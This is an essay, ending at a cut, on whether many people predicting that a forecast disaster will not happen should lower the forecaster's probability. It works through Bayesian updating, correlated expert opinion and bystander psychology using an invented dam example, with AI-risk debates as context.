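# Is a persistent chorus of optimists evidence against a pessimistic forecast?

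## The question and the probability it needs

When someone publicly forecasts a disaster, many people outside the forecaster's circle often reply that it will not happen. Whether their optimism is evidence against the forecast is a question in epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and reasonable belief. Much of the recent argument about it comes from the dispute over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity, but the same question arises when someone predicts that a dam will fail or a bank will collapse.

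In an invented case, an engineer studies a dam above a town and puts the probability that it will fail within twenty years at 50%. She publishes her report, and over the next month several hundred people write to her or to the newspapers to say that the dam will hold. Most of them run shops or sit on the council, and a few are engineers. Nobody offers a new measurement or an argument that she had not already considered, so she has learned only that these people think she is wrong. What probability of failure should she now give?

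One answer is that she should ignore the letters and stay at 50%, because people would have written them whether or not the dam was sound. Another is that she should count them and lower her estimate, because other people have judged the same question and reached the opposite view, and some of them may be her epistemic peers, people as well informed and as good at judging it as she is. A third answer, between these two, is that she should count the letters only to the extent that a sound dam would have brought her more of them than a failing one.

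Let H be the pessimistic forecast that a specified bad outcome will happen (here, that the dam will fail within twenty years), and let not-H be its denial. Let O be the chorus, the observation that many people outside the forecaster's circle say the bad outcome will not happen. An update is a change in the probability one gives a claim after learning something. The engineer must decide how far to update the probability of H after learning O.

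### Probability as degree of belief

The engineer's 50% measures how strongly she believes that the dam will fail within twenty years. Philosophers call this a degree of belief, or a credence. It is not a frequency, because there is only one dam, and it will either fail in that time or not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone whose credence in a claim is 0.5 should find it acceptable to pay up to $50 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true. This betting test is rough, because a person who hates gambling may turn down a good bet on something she firmly believes.

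Probability estimates for real and disputed disasters can be rough too. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton often gives a 10 to 20% chance that AI systems will wipe out humanity, and in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post he called that figure "just gut". A forecaster can use an updating method to work out which way to move such an estimate and roughly how far, but the method cannot make the estimate more precise.

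Most Bayesians accept two rules for credences. The first is that credences should behave as probabilities do, so that the credences in a full set of exclusive possibilities add up to 1. The second is that someone who learns that something is true should rule out every possibility in which it is false, then scale up their credences in the rest by a common factor until they add up to 1 again. If one remaining possibility was twice as credible as another before, it still is afterward.

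### Bayes' rule in odds form

Write P(H|O) for the probability of H once one has learned O, and P(O|H) for the probability of hearing the chorus if H is true. These are different quantities, and it is easy to confuse them. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(H|O) = P(O|H) × P(H) / P(O)

The same rule holds for not-H:

P(not-H|O) = P(O|not-H) × P(not-H) / P(O)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(O), which appears in both, and leaves

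P(H|O) / P(not-H|O) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(O|H) / P(O|not-H)]

The fraction on the left is the odds of H after hearing the chorus. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its denial, so a probability of 50% is odds of 1, and odds of 7 to 5 are a probability of 7/12. The first bracket on the right holds the odds before hearing the chorus. The second holds the likelihood ratio, P(O|H) divided by P(O|not-H), and the chorus affects the odds only through this ratio. The new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio.

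The observation counts against H if the ratio is below 1 and in favour of H if it is above 1. If the ratio is exactly 1, the odds don't change and the observation is not evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) states the general requirement that relevant evidence must be able to discriminate between the truth and the falsity of the hypothesis. A chorus of optimists, whatever its size, does not meet this requirement if it is equally likely whether H is true or false.

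The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence, but the final probability also depends on the starting probability. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give a medical example in which one person in 15,000 has a certain condition. A feature of the eyes appears in 70% of people who have it and in 7% of people who do not. The ratio is 10, which is respectable evidence, but a person with the feature still has less than one chance in a thousand of having the condition. Similarly, two people can agree on how strong the evidence from a chorus is and still disagree widely about the dam, because they started with very different probabilities.

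### The engineer's sum

Suppose the engineer decides that the probability of a chorus like the one she heard was 0.95 if the dam is going to fail and 0.99 if it is sound. The first probability might be slightly lower because a few people with access to the site would have noticed something and talked. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. Her old odds of failure were 1, so her new odds are about 0.96, which is a probability of about 49%.

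If she had published and heard no chorus, the probability that the dam is bad would have risen to about 83%. That outcome had a probability of 0.05 if the dam is bad and 0.01 if it is sound, a ratio of 5, so the odds would have gone from 1:1 to 5:1.

Counting cases gives the same result. Suppose 500 of 1,000 forecasts like hers come true. A chorus of optimists is present for 475 of those 500 and absent for 25. Of the 500 forecasts that don't come true, a chorus is present for 495 and absent for 5. In total, 970 forecasts have a chorus, and 475 of them (49%) come true. The other 30 have no chorus, and 25 of them (83%) come true.

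Hearing the chorus, which nearly always happens, lowers the engineer's probability of failure by one percentage point, while its absence, which is rare, would have raised it by 33. One point is well inside the margin of error of any honest forecast about a dam, so on these figures she can ignore her letters without making a noticeable mistake. But if a failing dam had only a 0.3 chance of drawing the chorus and a sound one a 0.9 chance, ignoring them would be a noticeable mistake, because the ratio would be one third and she should drop from 50% to 25%.

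### Conservation of expected evidence

The imbalance between the small fall and the large rise follows from a theorem. Conservation of expected evidence is the theorem that the average of one's possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, equals one's present probability. The proof takes two lines. Either the chorus comes or it does not, so

P(H) = P(H and O) + P(H and not-O)

and, by the definition of conditional probability,

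P(H) = P(H|O) × P(O) + P(H|not-O) × P(not-O)

The right-hand side of the second line is the weighted average. For the engineer, who had a 97% chance of hearing a chorus and a 3% chance of not hearing one, it comes to

0.97 × 49% + 0.03 × 83% = 50%

(The exact terms are 47.5% and 2.5%, so the rounding makes no difference.) Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for his pessimism about AI, proposed the name in his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Statisticians' older names for the result include the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations, according to the reference entry of the same title on LessWrong, a web forum where people have long argued about AI risk.

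A frequent small fall must therefore balance a rare large rise. In the engineer's case, the chorus is about 32 times as likely as its absence, but its absence would move her probability about 32 times as far. Before she publishes, she can be almost sure that she will end the month slightly less worried than she began it. That doesn't justify moving to 49% now, because her 50% already includes the small chance that the letters never arrive and she has to jump to 83%. The theorem fixes the average of her later probabilities, but she can still predict the direction of the most likely change.

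It does forbid treating every possible reaction as support. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their judges' reasoning in a book of 1631. The judges took a bad life as proof of guilt, but also a good one, since they reasoned that witches take care to appear virtuous. They treated both fear and calm in prison as proof. Anyone who watched a single trial heard only one of these arguments and might have found it plausible. Spee had seen enough trials to know that the judges would find guilt either way.

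A pessimist can make the judges' mistake too. The engineer might come to think that cheerful letters are a bad sign, because complacent towns neglect their dams. That view is coherent and amounts to a likelihood ratio above 1. If she swaps her two figures, the chorus raises her probability to 51%, but its absence would then have had to lower it to about 17%. If she would also have felt confirmed by a month in which the town agreed with her, she has made the mistake. The same rule applies to her critics. A councillor who takes public alarm as a sign of hysteria, and so as a reason to trust the dam, cannot also be reassured by public calm.

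### Two senses of "predictable"

Forecasters who dismiss a chorus often call it predictable, which can mean two things. "I knew they would say it" means that the forecaster gave the chorus a high probability, P(O), beforehand. "They would say it either way" means that P(O|H) and P(O|not-H) are equal, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Only this second claim, the invariance claim, makes the chorus worthless as evidence. How expected the chorus was does not enter the odds form of Bayes' rule, because P(O) cancels when one line of the rule is divided by the other.

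Medical screening shows the difference. Suppose that 1% of a clinic's patients have a disease, and that a test is positive for 90% of the patients who have it and negative for 95% of those who don't. Before seeing a patient's result, the doctor can be 94% sure that it will be negative. A negative result still cuts the patient's probability of disease from 1% to about 0.1%, because only 10% of sick patients get one, compared with 95% of healthy patients.

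Conversely, optimism can be unexpected without being evidence. Suppose a television comedian makes fun of the engineer's report, and thousands of people who had never heard of the dam write in to say that it is fine. The engineer did not expect this, but the comedian knows nothing about dams and would have made the same jokes about a sound one, so the response gives her no information about the concrete.

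The table varies the two things separately. Every row starts from a probability of 50%, and the figures are again invented.

| P(O given H) | P(O given not-H) | How expected the chorus was, P(O) | Likelihood ratio | P(H) after the chorus | P(H) if no chorus comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 97% | 0.96 | 49% | 83% |
| 0.97 | 0.97 | 97% | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 60% | 0.33 | 25% | 88% |
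| 0.10 | 0.10 | 10% | 1 | 50% | 50% |

The forecaster expected the chorus equally strongly in the top two rows, but the second is the only one where she is right to give it no weight.

"I knew they would say it" still has some merit as a reply, because being confident of an observation in advance limits how many percentage points it can move a forecast. Of the 1,000 imagined forecasts, only 30 met with no chorus. Even if disaster had followed all 30, it would still have followed 470 of the other 970, or 48.5%. So an engineer who starts at 50% and is truly 97% sure of hearing a chorus can drop by at most about 1.5 percentage points on hearing it. The two senses of "predictable" then lead to nearly the same practical advice, which may be why people confuse them. But the limit depends on the 97% being right, and once the letters have arrived, it is easy to believe that one was sure of them all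 along.

The disagreement about the dam depends on two numbers, P(O|H) and P(O|not-H), which are harder to estimate than the ones in the clinic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Bayes' theorem, people who disagree about a hypothesis can still agree on how well it predicts the data if they know an objective probability, or a frequency, or that the hypothesis logically entails the data. Scientists often design experiments so that one of these is available, but nobody designed the engineer's letters. A failing dam does not entail them, and there is no known objective chance that people in a doomed town will write cheerfully to the newspapers. We therefore have to use frequencies, meaning the record of how outsiders reacted to earlier warnings that came true and to earlier warnings that did not. Where that record is thin, we also need arguments about why people say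 that things will be fine.

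## The case for giving the chorus no weight

If a doomed town would send the engineer as many cheerful letters as a safe one, she can put them in a drawer and forget them. That is the invariance claim, and the case for giving a chorus no weight depends on it. Defenders of the policy usually add a worry about what would become of a forecaster who did let such letters move her. With both parts in place, the argument runs:

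1. If H is true, many outsiders will still say that the bad outcome will not happen.
2. They are no more likely to say so if H is false (the invariance claim).
3. An observation that is equally likely whether H is true or false is no evidence about H.
4. So the chorus is no evidence about H.
5. A forecaster who lowers her probability of H whenever she hears an optimist will lower it even if H is true, because optimists speak up then too.
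6. If they keep speaking up, her probability will end close to zero, and she will never recognise a bad situation while she is in one.
7. Nobody should follow a rule that makes bad situations impossible to recognise.

If we accept step 2, the first four steps are just Bayes' rule. The last three don't seem to need a premise like that. They appeal to the practical fear that someone whom cheerful company can talk out of her pessimism will be talked out of it everywhere, including in the one situation that kills her. Much of the argument's attraction comes from these last steps, because readers can feel their force without estimating any probabilities.

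This conclusion lets the engineer discount only the fact that a writer is optimistic, not any measurement or argument in the letter.

### Where the argument comes from

The numbered version is a reconstruction of an argument that people tend to voice in fragments. The closest published fragment comes from a September 2021 online chat between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was the more hopeful of the two. They were discussing whether anyone could align a very capable AI system, which roughly means getting it to do what its makers want without a disaster. Yudkowsky said that if the task was impossible, and he had correctly worked this out, he could still spend the rest of his life arguing with people who knew too little to rule out success. He added that this is "predictably how conversations go in possible worlds where the Earth is doomed".

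This is step 1, but step 2 is missing because Yudkowsky did not say how the conversations go in worlds where the Earth is fine. He also drew a milder conclusion than step 4. He suggested that a wise onlooker who could not judge the technical question might ask the optimist what knowledge, rather than ignorance, led him to think the task was doable, so that he would be surprised if it was not. Ngo called this a fair point, though he thought Yudkowsky's framing of the problem built in doom by default.

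Yudkowsky's question is worth putting to the people who wrote to the engineer. A shopkeeper who has never heard a reason why the dam might fail would write the same letter about almost any dam. Another engineer, who has read the seepage records and would be astonished by a failure, probably would not have written her letter if the records had been bad. So although Yudkowsky's remark comes closest to the argument for ignoring optimists, it also gives a method for finding the ones worth hearing.

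Yudkowsky gave a more personal reason for wariness when he and Ngo resumed their conversation. In 2008 he had debated the economist Robin Hanson about how quickly AI might become powerful, and had argued that an AI system could gain ability fast by improving its own design. Looking back, he thought he had let himself be influenced by an audience that was nodding along to Hanson, and had concentrated on answering Hanson's objections. He had therefore missed the duller possibility that systems would improve quickly because people gave them far more computing power, which he believes is what happened. This is his own account of his mistake, in a debate that he thinks events decided in his favour. But it does suggest a harm that the likelihood ratio leaves out, since the chorus affected which questions he spent his time on more than it lowered his probability.

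### The drift

A numerical example illustrates the fear behind steps 5 to 7. Suppose the engineer treats each optimistic letter as weak evidence against failure, with a likelihood ratio of 0.8, and multiplies her odds of failure by 0.8 for every letter she opens. The table shows how her forecast would change, and how the forecast of a colleague who started at 90% would change.

| Letters opened | Engineer, starting at 50% | Colleague, starting at 90% |
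|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 88% |
| 5 | 25% | 75% |
| 10 | 10% | 49% |
| 20 | 1% | 9% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 1% |

No single step looks unreasonable, but ten letters lower her probability of failure from 50% to about 10%, and twenty lower it to about 1%. If optimists write whether or not the dam is sound, her estimate falls in both cases. After 300 letters, her odds of failure would be about 1 in 10^29, an absurd level of confidence about concrete to get from a letters page. Giving each letter less weight only slows the process. Even at a ratio of 0.99, 300 letters would take her from 50% to under 5%.

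Conservation of expected evidence helps to show what has gone wrong. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith infers from this principle that, in theory, one should never think it more than 50% likely that one's credence in something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. If a credence of 1% had a better than even chance of becoming 2%, the average of its possible later values would be above 1%, even if it fell to zero in every other case.

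The same limit applies to the engineer's credence that the dam will hold, which starts at 50%. Under her rule, ten letters will raise it to about 90%. She can consistently give at most a 5/9 chance, or about 56%, to ending up there, because her expected future credence must equal her current 50%, and 5/9 of 90% is already 50%. Yet she is almost certain that ten letters will come, so her rule was inconsistent before she opened the first one. Carlsmith also applies the limit to people who dismiss AI risk. Someone at 1% or less should think it under 50% likely that they will ever be at 2%, and someone who is dismissive should be very confident that they will never become worried.

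The engineer left out the worried opinions. Suppose that each person in the town would be optimistic with probability 0.72 if the dam is bad and 0.9 if it is sound, which gives her ratio of 0.8. The same person would then be worried with probability 0.28 if the dam is bad and 0.1 if it is sound, so each worried opinion should multiply her odds of failure by 2.8. Suppose she starts at even odds and asks fifty people who judge independently. If the dam is bad, she will typically hear from about 36 optimists and 14 worriers, and her odds of failure will rise from 1 to about 590, a probability of 99.8%. If the dam is sound, she will typically hear from 45 optimists and 5 worriers, and her probability of failure will fall below 1%.

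A forecaster can give weight to every optimistic voice and still recognise the bad situation, provided that her ratio is right, the people are independent, and she also counts those who are not optimistic. The drift arises when she counts only the optimists, or uses 0.8 where the true ratio is 1. A rule is faulty if it lowers the probability of a coming disaster every time, but not if it does so only sometimes. A doctor who trusts a negative test will also sometimes be reassured about a sick patient. An otherwise correct use of the letters lowers the probability every time only if the ratio is wrong. Showing that 0.8 is wrong requires the invariance claim, so steps 5 to 7 are less independent than they looked.

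The drift is still worth taking seriously as a warning about a habit. Most people do not keep a tally. They take a little comfort from each confident remark but feel no corresponding alarm when an acquaintance changes the subject.

Missing a real disaster is much worse than worrying needlessly, and a defender might also say that the engineer should therefore refuse to be reassured. But that difference in harm should affect what she does about a possible disaster, not how likely she thinks one is. Even at a 10% chance of disaster, a dam above a town needs an urgent inspection, so she can order one and still treat the letters as evidence.

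### Optimists with something to lose

The most familiar reason people might be equally optimistic whether the forecast is right or wrong is self-interest. Suppose a mayor wants visitors to keep coming and would call the local dam safe whatever she knew about it. Her statement then has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so a sensible listener ignores it.

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published what became the standard model of cheap talk, meaning statements that require no sacrifice or commitment from the speaker. In the model, a speaker who knows a fact sends a message to a listener, who then chooses an action. The two would prefer somewhat different actions. The model always has an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither party gains by changing alone) in which the message is unrelated to the fact and the listener ignores the message.

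Whether the mayor can credibly tell the townspeople anything depends on how far their interests differ. In the usual textbook version, the soundness of the dam is a number between 0 and 1, and the townspeople at first consider every value equally likely. The mayor knows the number and wants them to believe it is higher by a fixed amount. Each side's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between what the townspeople end up believing and what that side wants them to believe. If the fixed amount is more than 0.25, nothing she says can carry information. If it is 0.1, she can credibly tell them whether the number is above or below 0.3. They settle on 0.65, the middle of the range from 0.3 to 1, if she says "above", and on 0.15 if she says "below". When the true number is exactly 0.3, she wants them to believe 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so she has nothing to gain by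 misreporting which side of 0.3 the number is on.

So a speaker's interest in reassuring people makes the reassurance worthless only when it outweighs what the speaker and the listener both want. The shopkeepers below the dam would lose trade if visitors were scared away, but they would also drown if the dam failed. The engineer has good reason to ignore a letter from the dam's owner, a company whose managers live elsewhere. She has less reason to ignore her neighbours on grounds of interest. A warning can also serve an interest, for example if her own firm would get the repair work.

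### Calm copied from calm

People with nothing to gain may still be calm because everyone around them is. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley tested this in 1968 by having students fill out a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. In five of eight groups of three students, nobody responded, even when the smoke was dense enough to make them cough. When two of the three people in the room were actors told to seem unconcerned, the real subject responded only 10% of the time.

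If each student in a group of three had behaved like a student alone, the chance that none would act would have been 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 1.6%. Nearly every group should have raised the alarm, but most did not. The usual explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky over nothing. Each student tries to look calm while glancing at the others to see whether they are worried, and sees other people trying to look calm. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

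The version with actors bears most directly on the invariance claim. The actors would have stayed calm whatever came through the wall, so their calm carried no information about the smoke, but it still swayed the subjects. The subjects' mistake was understandable, because they did not know that the other two were acting, and a stranger's calm is normally some evidence of safety. But the result shows that people can treat worthless reassurance as evidence without noticing, even with smoke in front of them. The basic finding, that people react less in passive company, has held up in repeated and varied versions of the experiment, though the effect tends to be weaker where the danger is plain.

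Pessimists about AI have drawn a further lesson from the experiment. A fire alarm is often weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, yet people who would sit through the smoke will leave when they hear the alarm, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it and that nobody will look foolish for leaving. If no comparable signal exists for dangerous AI, they argue, people may keep looking calm until very late, and their calm will be poor evidence of how close the danger is.

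The experiment's results do not, however, justify giving the chorus no weight at all. Suppose a caretaker outside the room thinks there is a 50% chance of smoke inside and can see only whether anyone gets up. With no smoke, presumably nobody raises an alarm. With smoke, a student alone stays put 25% of the time, so a lone student's calm has a likelihood ratio of 0.25 and should lower the caretaker's estimate to 20%. Groups of three stayed put in five cases out of eight, a ratio of about 0.63, which should lower it only to about 38%. With two actors in the room, the ratio rises to 0.9 and the estimate should fall only to about 47%. With just eight groups, the true share of silent groups could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to nine in ten. Still, it is fairly clear that copying made the students' calm much weaker evidence than it would otherwise have been, though the calm was close to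 worthless only when most of it was scripted.

### People who stay unmoved

Yudkowsky has proposed another mechanism, the Law of Continued Failure, which holds that people who were not persuaded by a good argument will mostly not be persuaded by a better one. He explains it in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the transcript of another chat from September 2021 (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's). His example is molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of machines atom by atom. In his view, Eric Drexler's popular book *Engines of Creation* had already made it obvious that such machines were possible. Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) then supplied detailed calculations, but these did not convince the people the earlier book had left unconvinced because, Yudkowsky says, they had already shown themselves immune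 to sensible arguments. He likewise expected that AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, would probably not persuade people who had doubted in 2008 that a superintelligent system could build nanotechnology. He did allow that a few people are close enough to being convinced that a better argument could persuade them.

If he is right, a chorus could go on unchanged while the evidence for H piled up, as step 1 requires. But the law applies only to rejections after the first. Suppose a councillor rejects the engineer's first report and later rejects her second, more detailed one. The likelihood ratio for the two rejections together is the ratio for the first multiplied by the ratio for the second given the first. If people who have said no once will nearly always say no again, whether the forecast is right or wrong, the second factor is close to 1 and the second rejection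 adds almost no evidence. The first rejection may still have been evidence, since the councillor may have turned down the first report because it was bad.

The law is a good reason not to count the same person twice, and following it would prevent a large part of the drift. But it doesn't show that the person's view should get no weight in the first place. Applying it is also circular, because calling a doubter immune to sensible arguments assumes that the arguments were sensible. A crank could use the same reasoning to dismiss readers who remain unconvinced after he has argued his case twice.

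Yudkowsky also thinks that optimism about AI survives because people keep their descriptions vague. He put this to Rohin Shah, a more hopeful AI researcher, in the last of the published conversations. According to the theory, someone who speaks of an AI system that "just helps humans" can picture it handing over complete designs for molecular factories when the question is how powerful it is, and giving a mathematician a hint when the question is how safe it is. The person never has to find one system that is both powerful and safe. Shah replied that he had enough evidence about his own thinking to reject the theory in his own case, and that he found stories of doom just as short of concrete detail. If he is right about that, vagueness can also sustain a chorus of pessimists. In either case, one can test an optimist's view by asking for a worked example, which the optimist is more likely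 to be able to give if the view is well founded.

In his talks with Ngo, Yudkowsky compared the people he argued with to inventors of perpetual-motion machines. He would talk someone out of one design, and they would come back with a more complicated one. The comparison shows how easily people can confuse two reasons for ignoring a chorus, that its optimism is no evidence and that the listener is already almost certain. Someone who knows some physics can ignore the inventors mainly for the second reason, because the laws of thermodynamics have made her almost certain. If she is 99.999% sure that no such machine works, a new design with a likelihood ratio of 0.5 would lower her confidence only to about 99.998%. She can be right to ignore the inventors even if their optimism is some evidence. A pessimist who feels nothing when he hears another optimist may be in the same position, and may be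 attributing his indifference to the invariance claim when it comes from his own confidence. The engineer, at 50%, can't do this. A ratio of 0.5 would lower her to 33%, so it matters a great deal to her whether the invariance claim is true.

### Equal likelihoods, or only high ones

Interest, copying, stubbornness and vagueness are all reasons to expect plenty of optimism when a disaster is coming, so they make P(O|H) high. The invariance claim is a different one, that P(O|H) is as high as P(O|not-H).

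A high P(O|H) helps, much as being sure of the chorus in advance did. P(O|not-H) is at most 1, so the likelihood ratio cannot be lower than P(O|H). If the engineer can show that P(O|H) is 0.95, that is for most purposes as good as invariance. "They would probably have said it anyway" is a much weaker defence than it sounds, because if she can show only that P(O|H) is 0.7, she might have to come down from 50% to 41%.

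She must also be careful about what she compares H with. In the preface to the *Discussion*, Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares says he thinks the world looks much as ours does now when a new technology is close, but that it might look much the same if the technology were a little way off. If the technology were very far off, the world would look different, because experts would be pointing to specific technical hurdles. On this view, the present scene distinguishes "close" from "very far" but barely from "a little far".

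The engineer's forecast could also be false in different ways. The dam might fail in twenty-five years instead of twenty, or it might last for centuries. P(O|not-H) is an average over these possibilities, weighted by how likely each would be if H were false. Suppose a dam with twenty-five years left would draw the chorus with probability 0.8, the same as a dam with less than twenty, while a thoroughly sound dam would draw it with probability 0.95. If the twenty-five-year dam and the sound dam are equally likely given not-H, P(O|not-H) is 0.875, the ratio is about 0.91, and her probability for H should fall from 50% to about 48%. If the dam is almost certainly sound given not-H, the ratio is about 0.84 and her probability should fall to about 46%. It is not enough to argue that a slightly better dam would draw the same letters, because she also has to consider a much better one.

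The argument so far uses only the fact that there was a chorus, but the engineer also knows how many letters came, in which weeks, and how many of the writers were engineers. Any exact description of a month's letters is improbable whether the dam is bad or sound. Both likelihoods are therefore small, the earlier limit doesn't help her here, and one likelihood could easily be three times the other. To justify giving the letters no weight, she would have to show that she was equally likely to receive these particular letters whether the dam was failing or sound. The mechanisms above show only that she would have received plenty of letters of some kind if it were failing.

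## The Bayesian reply: numbers, timing and independence

The main reply to the argument that the optimists' views deserve no weight starts from those details. Some people were almost certain to think the dam would hold, whether or not it was sound. But the engineer also knows roughly what share of people are optimistic, who they are and what reasons they give, and if she waits she can find out whether any of them change their minds after reading her report. Any of these could differ between a failing dam and a sound one.

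A vague description can have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 even when the details it covers do not. Suppose "most experts are optimistic" is equally likely whether the dam is failing or sound. That description covers every share of optimists from 51% to 100%. If some of those shares are more likely when the dam is sound, others must be more likely when it is failing, because the totals are equal. So when the engineer learns the actual share, she will usually have to raise or lower her probability that the dam is failing.

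### A hundred experts

Suppose she puts the letters aside, picks a hundred dam experts at random and asks each whether the dam will hold. If it is sound, each expert says yes with probability 0.85. If it is going to fail, each says yes with probability 0.70, because the signs are hard to read and most dams hold. Suppose for now that the experts are independent, so that if we already knew whether the dam was sound, learning one expert's answer wouldn't help us predict another's.

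Eighty-five of them say that it will hold. Each optimist multiplies the odds that the dam is sound by 0.85/0.70, or about 1.21, and each worrier multiplies them by 0.15/0.30, or one half. Together they give

(0.85/0.70)^85 × (0.15/0.30)^15 ≈ 450

The answers favour a sound dam by about 450 to 1, so the likelihood ratio for H is about 1/450. The engineer's probability for H should therefore drop from 50% to about 0.2%.

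Now suppose that only 70 say it will hold. Optimists still outnumber pessimists by more than two to one, but the same calculation, with 70 and 30 as the powers, gives about 1/1,300, so the answers now favour failure by about 1,300 to 1. The break-even point is about 78 optimists. A large optimistic majority can therefore be evidence of failure if a sound dam would have produced a larger one.

The table shows how the evidence grows as the description of the 85 optimists gets more exact.

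| What the engineer learns | Probability if the dam will fail | Probability if it is sound | Odds in favour of a sound dam |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one expert is optimistic | almost 1 | almost 1 | 1 to 1 |
| More than half are optimistic | almost 1 | almost 1 | 1 to 1 |
| At least 80 are optimistic | 0.016 | 0.93 | about 57 to 1 |
| Exactly 85 are optimistic | 0.00025 | 0.11 | about 450 to 1 |

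The case for giving the chorus no weight is correct about the first two rows. People who complain about a chorus also tend to describe it in those terms.

The 0.85 and the 0.70 are invented, and the result is very sensitive to them. If experts would be optimistic about a failing dam with probability 0.80 instead of 0.70, a count of 85 optimists would favour a sound dam by only about 2.3 to 1. The engineer may also doubt that the two probabilities differ at all. If she gives the invariance claim a 10% chance, any set of answers is at least a tenth as likely under H as under not-H, so the answers can never favour a sound dam by more than 10 to 1, however many experts she asks. If she gives the claim a 50% chance, the limit is 2 to 1.

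So she can avoid the figure of 450 without accepting the invariance claim, as long as she takes the claim seriously. But she still can't ignore the experts. If she gives invariance a 50% chance, 85 optimists should lower her credence in the pessimistic forecast from 50% to about 33%.

### How many opinions there are

The assumption of independence is harder to defend than the two probabilities. Dam experts learn from the same textbooks, read the same seepage records and talk to each other at conferences, so when one is wrongly calm about a dam, the others are more likely to be too.

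People who run surveys have a similar problem. Ten households on one street tell an interviewer less about a city than ten households scattered across it, because neighbours resemble each other. If any two answers have a correlation of r, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that everybody always answers alike, then n answers fix the average about as precisely as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Applied to experts, this gives an effective number of opinions, meaning how many independent opinions would carry as much information as the correlated ones. With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.2, it is 100/20.8, or about 5.

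We can correct the likelihood ratio by keeping the same average evidence per opinion but counting 4.8 opinions instead of 100. That means raising 450 to the power 0.048, which gives about 1.3. The engineer should then move from 50% to only about 43%.

| Correlation | Effective number of opinions | P(H) after 85 optimists | P(H) after 70 optimists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.2% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 50 | 4% | 97% |
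| 0.05 | 17 | 26% | 77% |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 43% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 47% | 54% |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice, cuts 450 to 1 to about 22 to 1. Asking more experts doesn't help much, because the effective number of independent experts can't exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.2, a million experts provide about as much evidence as five independent ones.

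The formula is an approximation from survey sampling, where it measures the precision of an average. It was not designed for likelihood ratios, and a fuller model can give a different answer. Suppose that shared training and data make the whole profession calmer or more worried together, so that the optimistic share varies from one sound dam to the next. The usual statistical model for this is the beta-binomial distribution. With the same averages of 85% and 70% and the same correlation of 0.2, it gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.02 for 85 optimists, which is practically no evidence. When experts' opinions shift together, they are often close to unanimous about a sound dam, so 85% is slightly less optimism than is typical. Seventy optimists favour failure by about 1.7 to 1. With this much correlation, the engineer should treat the 85 as weak evidence or none, and should not rely heavily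 on the exact figure of 43%.

The r in the formula should measure only the agreement left over after accounting for the dam's actual state. Good experts agree partly because they are all looking at the same dam and getting it right, and that agreement should not count against them. The philosopher Zach Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, considers two people who are each right five times in six and will agree about 72% of the time even if neither influences the other. The engineer could estimate r roughly from how often these experts have been wrong together about other dams.

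### Leaders and followers

The most obvious source of correlation is copying. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree, and whether it helps to count how many are on each side. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is therefore exactly as reliable as the guru, but once we know the guru's opinion, the followers' opinions give us no further evidence.

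His proof uses the odds form of Bayes' rule. Let L be the leader's statement that the dam will hold and F the follower's. The likelihood ratio for the two statements together is

[P(L|H) / P(L|not-H)] × [P(F|L and H) / P(F|L and not-H)]

The first bracket is the ratio for the leader alone. The second is what the follower adds. If the follower always repeats the leader, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1 and it drops out. It also drops out if the follower agrees 80% or 40% of the time, as long as the figure is the same whether the leader is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Barnett describes a student who rolls a die and copies his neighbour's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. If the neighbour is usually right, so is the student, and nobody can be sure in advance what he will write. But anyone who has already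 seen the neighbour's answer learns from the student's answer only whether he rolled a six.

This is the invariance claim again, applied to the followers once the leader has spoken. Its result is more modest here because it discounts the followers' opinions as evidence but not the leader's. If everyone who wrote to the engineer got their opinion from one retired dam inspector, their letters together provide only as much evidence as his opinion does.

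A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. Suppose an inspector and forty followers say that a dam will hold, while two engineers who worked separately say it will fail. The inspector and the two engineers are each right five times in six. The opinions of the forty-one together favour a sound dam by 5 to 1, and those of the engineers favour failure by 25 to 1, so the combined evidence favours failure by 5 to 1. In Goldman's own example, a layperson who knew how each side forms its beliefs should not side with creationists over evolutionary scientists, even if the creationists were more numerous.

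He describes two ways a second opinion can carry some weight of its own. The second person may reach it independently of the first, like another witness who saw the same accident from a different corner. Or she may start from the first person's reasons, look for flaws he never considered, and agree only after failing to find a fatal one. In both cases, she might have disagreed if the first person had been wrong.

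People's opinions can also lack independence when nobody has copied anyone. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge the sex of a chicken by how it struts, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody misapplies. If one of them says that a chicken is male, all the others will too, so a bystander should be 90% confident whether he hears one of them or all of them. Many of the letters about the dam may be like this. If several hundred people each thought, separately, "it has stood for forty years, so it will stand for twenty more", the engineer has received one argument several hundred times. She can weigh that argument once, according to how well the rule of thumb has worked for dams of this age.

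### Followers who choose their leader

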